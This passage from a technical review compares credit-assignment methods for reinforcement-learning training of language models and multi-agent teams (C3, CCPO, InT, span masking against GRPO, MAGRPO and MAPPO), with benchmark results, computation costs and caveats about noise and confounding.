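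Shifting the reward of every attempt at a problem by the same amount may also do little for training, because GRPO already subtracts the average over those attempts. A single Solver-only score for all the attempts would therefore cancel out, while a separate score for each attempt would add noise. Any gain would have to come from how CCPO rescales the credits or from the Solver's reward, which combines the scores with and without the Thinker. There was also little credit to divide, since removing the Thinker after training lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 4.6 points.

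The table compares the four methods. MATH500 contains competition problems and GSM8K contains grade-school ones. MAGRPO gives every message in a run the same credit, while MAPPO uses a learned critic.

| Method | Compared with | Results | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| InT | GRPO alone | 34.9% against 32.0%, averaged over four test sets, two of which allow eight tries per problem | Same 400 steps of reinforcement learning; finding and testing corrections and fine-tuning are extra |
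| Span masking | DAPO | GSM8K: 84.3% against 83.4%, 86.7% against 85.6%, 78.9% against 78.2%; no gain on code | Same 500 steps, but 32% to 74% more time |
| C3 | MAGRPO and MAPPO | MATH500: 82.8% against 74.5% and 69.3%; GSM8K: 93.4% against 93.4% and 92.9% | Same number of graded answers, fewer messages |
| CCPO | GRPO with a shared reward | MATH500: 1.0 to 2.2 points higher for four models; higher in 13 of 18 comparisons overall | Extra answers from the Solver alone; not matched |

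C3 has the best evidence of the four. It made a large gain on MATH500 across five training runs, without requiring extra answers to be graded. However, the models in those runs could write at most 512 tokens per message. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one training run per method, C3 improved on the starting model by an average of 2.3 points and MAPPO by 1.2, while MAGRPO became unstable. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO. The CCPO results come from single training runs, so gains of one or two points may be due to chance.

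### When effect-based credit helped

In the small tasks, the advantage of using estimated effects over standard methods depended most on noise that the agent cannot influence. The rewards from apples in Key-to-Door and the random rewards in Skill and Luck vary far more than the return from the decisive action. Without that variation, the standard methods matched the others. Grading math problems adds no such noise, so the noise comes from what the model or its teammates write next. C3 averages over several continuations to reduce it.

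Having only a few decisive inputs also helped, as in Fork. The results for span masking fit this pattern less clearly. It helped a little in arithmetic, where one calculation can determine the answer, but on MBPP+, a set of programming problems, its best result was 53.7%, compared with 54.2% for equal weights. Khandoga and colleagues suggest this is because many parts of a program have to be right at once. However, their software searched for calculations and sentences, not loops or conditions, which could also explain the result, and the test does not separate the two explanations.

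When rewards are delayed, effect-based credit has an advantage mainly over methods that pass value back step by step. REINFORCE and GRPO assign the final reward directly to the first action, along with the noise from everything that happened in between. For a language model with one reward at the end, delay therefore mostly adds noise. Results also depend on whether any run succeeds. The lock agents started with a perfect run, and InT's corrections produced successes on problems where GRPO had nothing to learn from.

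Simpler credit assignment did as well in several of the 2026 comparisons. With the same number of graded answers, MAGRPO tied with C3 on GSM8K and came within 0.2 points of it on CMATH, a set of Chinese elementary-school problems. The team already solved over 90% of the problems in both sets, so better credit assignment had little room to improve the results. When Li, Tian and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B with a different algorithm, GSPO, the model scored 87.0% on MATH500 with the shared reward and 84.4% with CCPO, although CCPO used more computation. They note that shared rewards remain competitive, especially when the Solver can answer many questions alone.

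C3 ranked messages much better than a critic trained on the same continuations, and giving the critic up to four times as much data did not close the gap. VinePPO's continuations had a similar advantage over PPO's value network. A critic still takes less computation per estimate, so it may be the better choice where continuations are long or the environment cannot be restored.

None of these training experiments tests confounding, because the agents learned from their own actions and had access to whatever influenced those actions. The improvements come from less noisy credit, better predictions or extra information such as reference solutions. Estimating effects could help much more when the log is confounded. In the note example, credit from a log of notes and outcomes would train the memory system to drop a helpful note, but credit from restored jobs would train it to show the note every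 time.
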